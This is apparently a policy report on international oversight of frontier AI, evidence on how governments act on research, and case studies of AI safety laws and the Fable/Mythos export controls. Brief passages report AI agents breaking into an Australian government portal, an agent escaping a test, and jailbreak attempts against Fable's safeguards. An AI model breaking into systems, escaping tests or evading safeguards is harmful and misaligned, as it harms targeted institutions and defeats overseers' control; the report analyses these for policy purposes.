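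News reports differ on how many countries signed the appeal. DC News' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* gives 22, but that is the number of signatures. The number of countries was 20, because two Finnish leaders signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The appeal stayed open, and 26 countries had signed by 25 September, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

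The first list included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but nobody from Latin America. Five of the testing network's ten members were on it. Britain and France were missing, even though Britain coordinates the network and France was trying to set up its own testing group through the G7.

Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) explains that the leaders' appeal creates no agency and defines no thresholds. The word "mandatory" appears in a request to companies, and none of the signatories promised to pass a law making the tests compulsory. Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address* therefore overstated the appeal when it described it as a demand for binding safety measures.

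*Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear programmes. Stubb also prefers that model, ideally within the UN, but told Politico he would keep other options open so that countries did not reject the idea just because of its UN link. Støre hoped that the G7, and the G20 under Britain's coming presidency, would take up the idea, since both are smaller than the UN.

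The nuclear comparison is useful but limited. Inspectors can measure uranium and check whether any is missing, but anyone who has a model's weights can copy them and leave the original intact. The large data centres needed to train frontier models are easier to find, so verification might have to begin there. A threshold for convening states would also require a way to test whether a model has crossed it, and METR's small supply of long tasks shows that such testing is already hard.

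Other governments have suggested different routes. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed considering a UN framework convention like the one on climate change. China didn't sign the appeal, but its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, supported a governance framework based on consensus. China may therefore be open to an international body even if it dislikes this proposal or the countries behind it.

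### The American objection

The day after the appeal, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, explained the position to the Security Council on 23 September. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that he accepted international dialogue but said elected national representatives should make the rules. He also argued that countries would prosper by adopting the technology, not through a global regulator.

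The argument about elected representatives is strong against a body that could overrule Congress, but weaker when a model causes harm abroad. Australian voters, for example, have no say in American law, yet OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). Australia's prime minister was among the first to sign the appeal.

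Trump gave a more competitive reason after he met Xi Jinping later that week. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to The Irish Times. That worry is reasonable if foreign inspectors might see a model's weights or a company's training methods, but a report that an agent has escaped from a test reveals much less. Trump seems to partly accept this distinction, because he and Xi agreed on a hotline for warning each other about high-risk incidents.

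The United States has also rejected a far more modest plan than the Finnish-Norwegian one. France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026, proposed a high-level group to evaluate advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. Its digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, held ministerial meetings in September and October but reached no agreement. She told the French Senate that the United States had asked the others to wait for the results of its own assessment, according to To Pontiki's *Μπλόκο των ΗΠΑ στη γαλλική πρωτοβουλία για την ασφάλεια της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico report. A White House official said the plan was vague and would create needless bureaucracy.

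The complaint about bureaucracy is partly fair, because five of the G7 countries already belong to the testing network, and Germany and Italy are represented there through the EU. But the network has concentrated on test methods, while the French group would have brought in ministers and covered incidents. A government that learns of an attack by a rogue agent needs to warn others within hours and can't wait for a yearly workshop.

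France plans to continue the work in Europe through INESIA and Inria and to reopen the G7 talks in December, according to UA.News' *USA nie poparły francuskiej inicjatywy dotyczącej bezpieczeństwa zaawansowanej AI* (2026). Virkkunen of the EU told a conference in the autumn that regulation could help innovation by building trust, and called for national safety organisations to cooperate more closely, Uuk reported. After the Democrats won Congress in November, von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global rules with its members, though she expected this to take time. But Trump repeated his opposition to "globalist regulation" at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November.

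Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and three European civil society groups have urged EU leaders to support it, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, used to chair. That board coordinates national financial authorities but cannot legally compel them to act. If Canada intends a similar design, the proposed board would address Kratsios's objection to a global regulator. It might still face the objection that the White House raised against the French group, which also would have had no power to regulate.

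## What studies of government show about the use of research

Experiments in Brazil, the United States and Canada suggest that politicians and officials will often act on research, mostly when the change costs little and fits work their office already does. When researchers compared weak and strong results in American cities, the strength of the evidence made surprisingly little difference to whether the cities acted on it. None of these experiments was about AI, and the policies they tested were much less controversial than rules for AI companies.

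### What counts as use

*The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (Weiss, 1979) described seven ways of thinking about the use of research, which later writers usually reduce to three. In direct use, a finding leads to a particular decision, as when a city learns that reminder letters persuade more people to pay their taxes and starts sending them. Conceptual use changes how officials understand a problem without settling any one decision. The third is use as ammunition, when people who have already taken a side cite research to defend their position. A minister can even use an unfinished study this way, by refusing to act until the results arrive.

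Weiss thought conceptual use was the most common. In an earlier article, which Conaway quotes in an essay for educators, she argued that officials use research more to understand a problem than to find a solution. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Using Research* adds process use, in which people change how they think or work because they took part in the research. For example, city staff who help design a trial may start asking for evidence about other programmes, whatever the trial finds.

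Some of these kinds of use are easier to see than others. Researchers can check for direct use by comparing a decision with the finding behind it. Conceptual use may appear only years later, in the questions that officials think to ask. Research used as ammunition is cited often but may not have changed anyone's mind.

Democrats and Republicans in the United States differ in how often they cite science in policy documents and in which papers they cite. Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025), in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, examined 49,345 documents from congressional committees and 191,118 from ideological think tanks. Committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those under Republican control. Of the papers that committees cited at least twice, both parties had cited 31.1%, compared with an expected 58.7% if party made no difference.

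The gap remained when the researchers compared documents with almost identical titles. In one pair, a left-leaning and a right-leaning think tank wrote about the minimum wage and cited 62 papers between them, only one of which both cited. The left-leaning think tank focused on who gains and loses from a higher minimum wage, and the right-leaning one focused on employment.

This looks like people using research to defend positions they already hold, but people who sincerely care about different effects would also read different papers. Many of the committee documents consist of witnesses' statements, so the figures partly reflect whom the majority invites to speak.

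### Relevant, credible and legitimate

In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2003) set out an influential theory that scientific advice is more likely to work when its users see it as salient, credible and legitimate at the same time. Advice is salient if it is relevant to a decision someone has to make, credible if it meets scientific standards, and legitimate if the people it affects think its producers were fair and took their interests into account.

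A seasonal rainfall forecast shows why all three matter. Farmers can't use it if it arrives after planting, and won't trust it if the last few were wrong. They may ignore even a timely, accurate forecast if they believe the forecasters work for the banks that lend to them.

Improving one quality can damage another. Consulting more groups may make a report more legitimate but also delay it until after the decision is made. Scientists may trust a report less if politicians helped write it. In a related working paper, Cash, Clark and colleagues explore these trade-offs in water management, farming research, El Niño forecasts and North Atlantic fisheries. They also discuss the idea that advice must meet a minimum threshold for each quality to be of any use.

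Their solution is a boundary organisation, which works between science and politics and is accountable to both. Scientists can object if it misrepresents the evidence, and politicians can withdraw their support if its work doesn't help them. Its staff translate questions and answers between the two groups and settle disputes about what the organisation should study.

The theory is plausible, but its evidence comes from case studies, and the three qualities are easier to recognise afterwards than in advance. For example, an adviser looks credible once a government has followed their recommendations. Experiments avoid some of this hindsight bias, but each tests only a small part of the theory.

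### When politicians hear about a result

The most direct evidence that research can change policy comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) studied 1,818 mayors at a national convention in 2016. The researchers invited 881 of the mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. A local presenter explained what earlier trials had found and gave the mayors a short written summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent reminders.

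In municipalities whose mayors received no invitation, 31.7% did. Attending the session raised the probability by 10.3 percentage points. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came, however, and the more interested ones may have been more likely to come. The researchers therefore compared everyone they had invited with everyone they had not, and adjusted for attendance:

effect of attending = difference in adoption ÷ difference in attendance

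The estimate for attending implies that the invitation itself raised adoption by only about four points. The estimate for attending is also uncertain, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21.

Tax officials in the same municipalities gave similar answers, which makes it less likely that the mayors exaggerated to please the interviewers. It is less clear what persuaded the mayors. Hjort and colleagues accept that some may simply have learned that reminder letters existed, and that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. Other possible reasons are that the letters were cheap and brought in money, and that the mayors heard about them at an event run by an organisation they trusted.

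A separate experiment with 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, tested whether they cared about the quality of research. Each could give up lottery tickets to learn what a study had found about early childhood programmes, and on average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Most then moved their estimates towards the study's result, though about a quarter did not change them.

The officials gave more weight to larger studies, but less than statistical theory suggests they should have. Suppose someone's new estimate gives a weight of *π* to a study and 1 − *π* to what they believed before. Under simplifying assumptions, the weights for two studies with sample sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂ should satisfy:

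[*π*₁ / (1 − *π*₁)] ÷ [*π*₂ / (1 − *π*₂)] = *n*₁ / *n*₂

A study from Colombia had 10.9 times as many participants as one from Jamaica, so officials should have given it 10.9 times as much weight, but they gave it only 1.8 times as much. They may have trusted the small study too much, the large one too little, or both. A tester who spends heavily on a larger sample may therefore get little extra attention for it.

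### When governments already have the result

American cities that ran their own trials had the results but usually failed to act on them. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team, which tests small changes to official letters and emails. A typical trial compared an ordinary letter about unpaid fines with a simpler one. City staff helped design each trial and received a plain report of the results, and the Team tried to test only changes the city could keep.

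The cities adopted the new version after only 27% of the trials. Adoption was 25% when the new version had done worse than the old one and 30% when it had done significantly better. It rose from 17% for the smallest third of effects to 38% for the largest third, but chance could explain that difference.

Whether the city already sent the letter or email mattered much more. Cities kept using the version from the trial in 14 of the 21 cases where it changed an existing letter or email, but in only 6 of the 52 where it was a new one. That is a gap of 55 percentage points, while academics and people who work on such trials had expected 11.

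DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to organisational inertia. An existing letter has a budget, someone who sends it and a date when it goes out, so improving it only means changing the text. When a trial of a new letter ends, nobody has the job of sending it again. Printing and postage costs can't explain much of the gap, because the gap was similar for emails. Differences in how well cities are run can't explain it either, since it also appeared between trials within the same city.

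The researchers did not assign trials to new or existing letters at random, so a hidden difference could still matter. For example, a department may care more about letters it already sends. City employees said it would help most if their leaders made adoption a priority, and they ranked stronger evidence and reminders as least helpful. Staff turnover may also have reduced adoption, because cities adopted 33% of the changes when their original contact still worked there and 19% when that person had left.

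The results from Brazil and the American cities can be reconciled. When DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data, the information seemed to have more effect on municipalities that already sent taxpayers some kind of message, although they note that another model could also explain this. A lack of information can keep a mayor from adopting a policy, but once the mayor knows about it, the obstacle may be the lack of someone whose job is to carry it out.

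### Meetings, messages and brokers

If officials lack time to find research or people to explain it, regular contact with researchers might help. Crowley, Scott and colleagues tested this in the US Congress in *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (2021). They randomly assigned 96 congressional offices to a programme, the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, or to a comparison group that received publicly available material. Programme staff asked each office what it needed to know about child and family policy, then arranged meetings with suitable researchers. They also divided 226 researchers between the programme and ordinary training.

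About six months later, offices in the programme rated the conceptual value of research 7% higher than the comparison group did. They did not rate it higher for making specific decisions or for winning arguments. In the programme group, 23.3% more offices introduced bills that referred to research.

Those results are promising but fairly weak. The difference in conceptual value had a *p*-value of 0.04, but Crowley and colleagues also tested two other kinds of value, and a common correction for three tests would require a *p*-value below about 0.017. A bill could also count as using research because it called for a new study, and the trial did not examine whether the bills became law or had better contents. Crowley and Scott (2023) recognise part of this problem in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, where they argue that the quality of the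 research terms in a bill matters as well as their presence.

There is better evidence that congressional staff want this kind of help. According to *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*, ten offices made 79 requests for briefs, speakers and other support during an earlier pilot.

Canadian researchers had already tested whether personal help works better than a simple message. Dobbins, Hanna and colleagues (2009), in *A randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of knowledge translation and exchange strategies*, divided 108 public health departments into three equal groups. All of them could use an online library of research reviews. One group also received seven weekly emails, each linking to a review about healthy body weight in children. Another received the emails and help from a knowledge broker, a specialist who helped officials find research and apply it to their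 decisions.

None of this had a significant effect on the main outcome, which was how far officials said research had influenced a recent decision. The researchers also counted how many policies and programmes supported by evidence each department ran. This number rose by 1.67 more in the email group than in the group with only the library, while the broker group did no better than the library group.

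The emails seem less successful given the groups' starting points. The email group began with about one policy fewer than the library group and ended with about 0.7 more, so part of its gain may have been a return to normal after an unusually low start. A different person also answered the second survey in 30% of departments, which could easily have changed the count.

One full-time broker served 30 departments, and about 30% of them made little or no use of the service. Brokers seemed to help where officials placed a low value on research, whereas emails worked best where officials already valued it. Dobbins and colleagues suggest that enthusiastic departments mainly need to receive the right evidence, while others need help to start using it. *The effectiveness of knowledge translation strategies used in public health* covers five randomised trials, and this trial was the only one with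 a significant change in practice.

Officials and researchers often give a different diagnosis. *A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence by policymakers* (Oliver, Innvar and colleagues, 2014) collected studies of what helps or prevents the use of research. It found 145, according to *Reducing the global burden of Preterm Birth through knowledge transfer and exchange*. The most common factor was access to research and better dissemination, which appeared in 63 of the studies, while collaboration between researchers and policymakers appeared in 49.

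These numbers measure how often a factor came up, not how much difference it made. Limited access is also an easy barrier to admit, because it makes nobody look bad. The Canadian departments that received only the online library had access to good reviews but ran no more evidence-based programmes than before. The American cities had results from their own residents but usually didn't act on them. Access is necessary, but these experiments suggest that it is often not the main obstacle.

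### Three institutions with long records

An experiment that lasts a year or two can't show how a permanent advisory body works. Legislators tend to like the idea of one. In *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators to Non-Partisan Research*, all the participants thought that setting up or expanding independent research agencies would do most to improve the use of evidence. Evidence on whether such bodies influence decisions has to come from their history, and three of them took very different approaches.

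| | Office of Technology Assessment | National Transportation Safety Board | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1972; closed in 1995 | 1967 | 1988 |
| Who controls it | Twelve members of Congress, half from each party | Five presidential appointees, at most three from one party | Member governments |
| What it produces | Policy options | Accident investigations and recommendations | Summaries of research |
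| Who must answer | Nobody | The US Transportation Department, within 90 days | Nobody |
| Acceptance rate | None, as it made no recommendations | Over 80%, by its own count | None, as it makes no recommendations |

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to have its own source of advice on subjects such as energy, medicine and defence. The Office was close to a textbook boundary organisation because politicians from both parties chose its subjects, outside experts reviewed its work, and its reports explained the options without recommending one.

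The influence of the US Office of Technology Assessment is hard to measure. In 1983, for example, the Office found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees. Congress banned most such screening by private employers in 1988. The report may well have helped, but trade unions and civil liberties groups were also campaigning for a ban.

Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 and promised to cut spending, including on Congress itself. The Office cost only about $20m a year, but critics said it was slow and duplicated work done elsewhere. Some Republicans also remembered its sceptical reports on President Reagan's missile defence plan. Congress stopped funding it in 1995 without repealing the law that created it. That law is still in force, which shows that writing the US centre into law would not guarantee that it stays open.

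The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents. It has no power to regulate, but it can demand evidence, and it publishes its findings. When it makes a recommendation to the transportation secretary, the law requires a written reply within 90 days. The secretary must say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, and must give reasons for a refusal.

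The board's acceptance rate calls for some caution because the board itself decides whether a reply is acceptable, and it can accept a different measure from the one it proposed. It also chooses what to recommend, so it could raise the rate by asking for easier changes. The rate also doesn't measure how quickly recommendations are carried out. In 1970, after a collision in Connecticut, the board began calling for systems that stop trains automatically. Congress required them on many lines in 2008, soon after a crash in California killed 25 people, and railways finished installing them in 2020.

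Companies have reasons to cooperate with the board, because manufacturers and airlines can help to establish the facts of an accident, though not to analyse the cause, and nobody can use the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Members serve five-year terms, and by law the president can remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The law did not stop President Trump from dismissing the vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, and Brown had to go to court to challenge the decision.

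Line-by-line approval makes it harder for governments to later reject the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but it is slow. The panel published six full assessments between 1990 and 2023.

Governments don't always welcome a report they have approved. At the Paris climate conference in 2015, they asked the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for a report on 1.5°C of warming. When it was ready in 2018, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait opposed a statement that "welcomed" it.

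In Britain the same report led to a law within nine months. In response to it, the government asked its statutory adviser, the Climate Change Committee, whether to set a stricter emissions target. The committee recommended net zero by 2050, and Parliament made this binding in June 2019. Public protests and support from all the main parties also helped. But Britain already had a climate law with an emissions target, so ministers only had to change a number, much as the American cities only had to change the wording of a letter.

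### How much applies to AI

AI differs from tax letters and train brakes in ways that make some of these lessons weaker and others more important.

Evidence about AI loses its value quickly. *Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers* points out that academic research usually takes years, while a politician may have only weeks or months to promote a policy. AI testers can work much faster than academics usually do, as UK AISI did with Mythos. But if the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about fourteenfold in 18 months, roughly the time the Office of Technology Assessment might have spent on one report. The IPCC's pace would be far too slow for questions about particular models, although it could suit questions whose answers change more slowly, such as which testing methods are reliable.

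A rule that refers to future tests would stay useful longer than one based on a single result. A government could decide in advance what must happen if any model passes a certain test, and testers could update the test without a new law. This would also deal with the inertia that DellaVigna and colleagues found, because officials would already have a procedure for acting on the next result.

Secrecy mainly damages the credibility and legitimacy of tests, because outside researchers can't check them for mistakes and opponents can reasonably suspect that the government has released only the results that suit it. A minister can still use a confidential briefing directly, but secrecy prevents most conceptual use, which depends on many people reading a finding and slowly changing how they see a problem. The US centre's work lost credibility, legitimacy and most conceptual use when officials reportedly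 told the centre to stop publishing its assessments.

Unlike British and American AI testers, the transport board has a legal right to the evidence, so an airline can't refuse to hand over a flight recorder. The board also investigates after a crash, when everyone can see the damage, while an AI tester often has to argue that a model could cause harm in future. Developers can more easily dispute such a finding, and politicians have less reason to act on it quickly.

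Political conflict is probably the largest difference. Hjort and colleagues deliberately chose a policy that was cheap and not obviously sensitive, and no industry lobbied against reminder letters. A rule that delayed the release of a profitable model would have powerful opponents, so a similar briefing would probably achieve less than the 45-minute one in Brazil did. But a warning about a serious attack can reach a prime minister much faster than a study of tax payments could.

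Better evidence will not settle many of these conflicts, because the same result can support opposite policies. If a test shows that a model can break into well-defended networks, one politician may want to restrict the model and another may want to give it to defenders as soon as possible. Both can cite the test accurately and still disagree about how likely attackers are to get the model, how quickly defenders can use it and how much risk is acceptable, none of which the test measures.

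A duty to reply, like the one the transport board relies on, might be the easiest part of these designs to copy. UK AISI and the US centre could make formal recommendations to ministers or agencies, who would have to accept or refuse them publicly within a set time. Neither body would need power over companies. Outsiders could also calculate how often recommendations are accepted, which they can't do while the institutes mostly publish findings without saying who should act on them. British ministers already reply to parliamentary committee reports, normally within two months, so the government could extend that routine to UK AISI's recommendations.

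## Cases where AI safety research did or did not reach policy

Experiments on tax letters and congressional offices compared governments that received research with those that did not. Nobody has run such an experiment for AI safety, so the evidence has to come from individual decisions.

Process tracing tests a claim of influence by looking for the traces that each step from research to policy would have left. Timing can rule influence out, since a report can't have caused a decision that came before it, but a report that came first may still have made no difference. Shared wording between the report and the policy is better evidence, especially if the phrase is unusual and has no other likely source. Testimony is most useful when it comes from people who gain nothing by giving it. A researcher also has to check whether a rival explanation, such as lobbying or an election, would have left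 the same traces.

How much a trace should change someone's mind depends on a ratio:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the trace if the research mattered ÷ chance of the trace if it did not)

A minister's public praise for a report is weak evidence that the report influenced policy, because ministers may also praise reports that merely agree with them. If they praise 90% of the reports that persuaded them and 80% of those that merely agreed with them, praise multiplies the odds that a report mattered by only 1.1. A distinctive clause copied from the report might be much stronger evidence. If such copying appears in 40% of cases where the report mattered and 5% where it did not, it multiplies the odds by eight. Both sets of percentages are invented for illustration.

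Most reports of success come from people with a reason to claim it. Research groups must show their donors results, politicians like to say that experts support their bills, and companies that a government has tested their models. Few people have a similar reason to publicise a report that officials ignored, so the public record probably contains too few failures.

### California's expert report and SB 53

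In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the largest models to hire outside auditors and to be able to shut their models down. The same day, Newsom announced that three experts would advise him on AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment. Their working group published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version in June. The group wanted developers to disclose more about their safety practices and favoured evaluations by outsiders. It also wanted the state to protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports.

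Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, that September. It requires major AI companies to disclose their safety protocols (Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*). It also creates a way to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, protects whistleblowers, and sets civil penalties that the attorney general can enforce (California Governor's Office, 2025).

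The law therefore matches much of the report, and the law's opening section credits the working group by name. Wiener added the transparency rules in July 2025, about three weeks after the final report, and said he had based them on it. But he needed the governor's signature, so he had good reason to credit the governor's advisers whether or not they had changed his mind. SB 1047 had already contained safety protocols, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, so Wiener did not get these ideas from the report. He may also have added the rules in July because the US Senate had removed a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill on 1 July, which made it more worthwhile to expand a state bill.

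The report probably influenced Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 more than it influenced the bill's contents. He had vetoed SB 1047 and asked for advice. A year later he had a report from experts he had chosen and a bill he could present as following it. However, SB 53 was clearly less demanding than SB 1047, and he might have signed it without any report.

The working group's influence did not extend to mandatory audits. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and send the results to the attorney general, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law does not require this. The working group had supported outside evaluation without prescribing compulsory audits, so legislators could drop them and still say that they had followed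 the report. OpenAI and Meta had fought a lobbying battle over the bill, according to *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025). Legislators may have dropped the audit requirement because of this pressure, the earlier veto, or both.

In 2026 Anthropic announced that Cuéllar, one of the report's leaders, would become its first chief global affairs officer. SB 53 covers Anthropic, which had endorsed it. The appointment can't have shaped the law, which came first, but it may make some people doubt the group's independence.

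SB 53 also gives later research a regular opportunity to influence the law. The California Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, taking account of new technology, international standards and the views of interested groups. This duty establishes a routine for revising the law, whereas American cities mostly failed to act on the results of their own trials when doing so required a new routine.

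### How the company safety framework became law

The safety protocol that SB 53 requires began as a proposal for voluntary company policies. In September 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed that companies publish "responsible scaling policies". A company would say in advance which dangerous capabilities its present safeguards could handle, test its models for them, and stop if a model's capabilities went beyond that limit. Anthropic had published the first such policy a week earlier and thanked ARC Evals for its help. The two groups had evidently worked on the idea together, so we can't tell from the dates whose it was.

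The British government picked up the idea within weeks. Before the Bletchley summit, it asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, and its guidance included a section on "responsible capability scaling". The phrase is so unusual that a link with METR and Anthropic is very likely. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks. Legislators and regulators then turned the promise into a series of legal texts.

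| Text | What the developer does | Duty to stop | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal (2023) | Publishes its limits and tests for them | Yes, if safeguards are too weak | Suggested |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Publishes a framework with risk thresholds | Yes, but voluntary | Encouraged |
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | Gives the AI Office a framework and follows it | Yes, unless the developer judges the risks acceptable | Required, with exceptions |
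| California's SB 53 (September 2025) | Publishes a framework and follows it | No | The developer describes any that it uses |
| New York's RAISE Act (signed December 2025) | Much the same as in California | No | Much the same as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Much the same as in California | No | Annual audits from 2028 |

The American laws are clearly related in their wording. California and Illinois both require a "frontier AI framework", and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says the Illinois bill largely mirrors California's law. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with amendments that removed the ban and brought the Act close to California's SB 53. The Act takes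 effect in January 2027.

These similarities show that states copied one another. They are weaker evidence that METR's work caused the laws, because by 2025 legislators could take the idea directly from the companies. METR's proposal was also a policy design rather than a research finding, so its spread is weak evidence about whether test results persuade legislators.

Developers influenced the legal texts first by writing the earliest frameworks, which gave legislators a model that companies had already accepted. While drafting the EU Code, independent experts also met developers in separate workshops, in addition to a consultation with about a thousand participants. In California, OpenAI and Meta lobbied over a duty that largely resembled what the biggest companies had already promised in Seoul.

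The laws' requirements reflect this influence. In California, a large developer has to describe in a framework how it approaches certain high-risk situations, but it sets its own thresholds. A developer with a lax framework can therefore comply as easily as one with a strict framework. Developers can also change their frameworks later if they publish the new version and their reasons.

The duty to stop is potentially the most expensive part of METR's proposal, and none of the three American laws contains it. Outside checks survived in the EU Code, with exceptions, and in Illinois. If METR's argument had decided what went into the laws, the expensive parts should have survived along with the cheap ones. The pattern suggests that companies influenced the American texts more than the European one. The difference could also arise because the EU Code only sets out a way to comply with a law already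 in force, whereas each American state needed a majority to pass a new one.

A framework is more effective as law than as a voluntary promise, even if companies largely wrote it for themselves. A developer that ignored its Seoul commitment risked only its reputation, but in California it now risks a penalty. Employees who report a serious danger there also have legal protection.

### Licensed verifiers and the companies that backed them

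Independent verification organisations, which the nonprofit Fathom proposed in 2025, became part of California law the following year. According to CIO Dive, Governor Newsom signed two bills in September 2026: SB 813, which sets out a framework for these organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency.

The route from proposal to law is unusually easy to follow. Fathom was the official sponsor of SB 813, which in California means the outside group that promotes a bill and helps its author. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, used Fathom's term for the new bodies. The same term appears in the draft Great American AI Act, which would require large developers to hire a licensed verifier twice a year.

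*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presents his law as carrying out a main recommendation of the governor's expert group. The group did make that recommendation, but the dates don't support it as the origin of the two laws. By 3 April 2025, AB 1405 already contained a scheme for enrolling auditors, according to the California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *AB 1405* (2025), and the group's final report came out in June. The report may have helped the bills pass, because it gave the governor another reason to sign.

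SB 813 became weaker, or at least simpler, as it moved through the legislature. As it stood in June 2026, the bill would have created a seven-member commission to write one set of standards for what state law already requires and another for the best current practice. Registered auditors could check compliance with the first set, but only the verification organisations would be qualified to check compliance with the second. By then the Senate had passed the bill 31 to 7.

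The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the commission's seven members could not know enough about medicine, finance, cybersecurity and every other field in which people use AI. It also asked whether the standards would be advisory or would work as rules made without the usual public consultation. Encode, an advocacy group, asked for the legislature to appoint some of the commission's members. After the signing, McNerney's office described a voluntary framework under the state's Government Operations Agency, with working groups to identify standards, and did not mention a commission.

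Voluntary verification looks like a smaller advance when compared with the audit requirements that California rejected. By July 2026 the state had not enacted any law requiring an independent audit of an AI system. Legislators had removed audit requirements from SB 53 and from a 2025 law on companion chatbots, and Newsom had vetoed a bill on children's chatbots, an earlier version of which had included one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and by what standards. Its evidence was a letter in which business groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent", but they wrote it to oppose AB 1405, the bill that would set up a register of auditors. Their argument may have been sincere, and they may have disliked the details of the register, but the letter doesn't show that they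 would accept audits once standards exist.

OpenAI and Anthropic backed the two California laws. Supporters can take this as a sign that outside checks are workable and that the companies take the risks seriously. Anthropic's record gives this view some support. In 2024 it argued for third-party testing but thought it too early to settle the details. In June 2026 Dario Amodei called for compulsory tests of models above a certain size and a power to block or reverse their release. At the same time, Anthropic published a plan that would let evaluators see unredacted risk reports and publish almost any criticism, provided they didn't disclose confidential information. Both companies also supported the Illinois bill, which includes compulsory audits.

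A sceptic can point out that backing SB 813 commits a developer to almost nothing, because nobody has to use a verifier. A voluntary scheme may even help companies by making stricter rules seem less urgent. The Illinois audits are a greater burden, but they mainly check whether a developer has complied with a law under which it writes its own framework, so an auditor could approve a company that had fully followed a poor one. The law applies to companies with more than $500m in revenue, for which an annual audit is also a small expense.

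The two readings lead to different predictions about how the companies would respond to a bill that lets an independent evaluator delay a release. If they want real outside judgement, they should support the bill and spend money lobbying for it. If they mainly want to avoid stricter rules, they should oppose it but support voluntary schemes and checks on paperwork. In an essay, Anthropic endorsed giving evaluators this power, but its lobbying on an actual bill would be better evidence.

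### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private groups and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities.

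On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. This was the first time the administration had ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

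Officials, journalists and the company have given different reasons for the order.

| Explanation | Who gives it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The government's own evaluation found too much risk | Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau | The government showed Anthropic no test results of its own |
| A warning from Amazon alarmed senior officials | Press reports, mostly from unnamed sources | Kessler denied that the order was based on a phone call |
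| Anthropic responded recklessly to the warning | An unnamed senior official | It explains the speed of the order better than the original worry |
| A group linked to China may have used the same jailbreak | Semafor, a news website | The evidence is unknown, and Anthropic says that officials never raised it |

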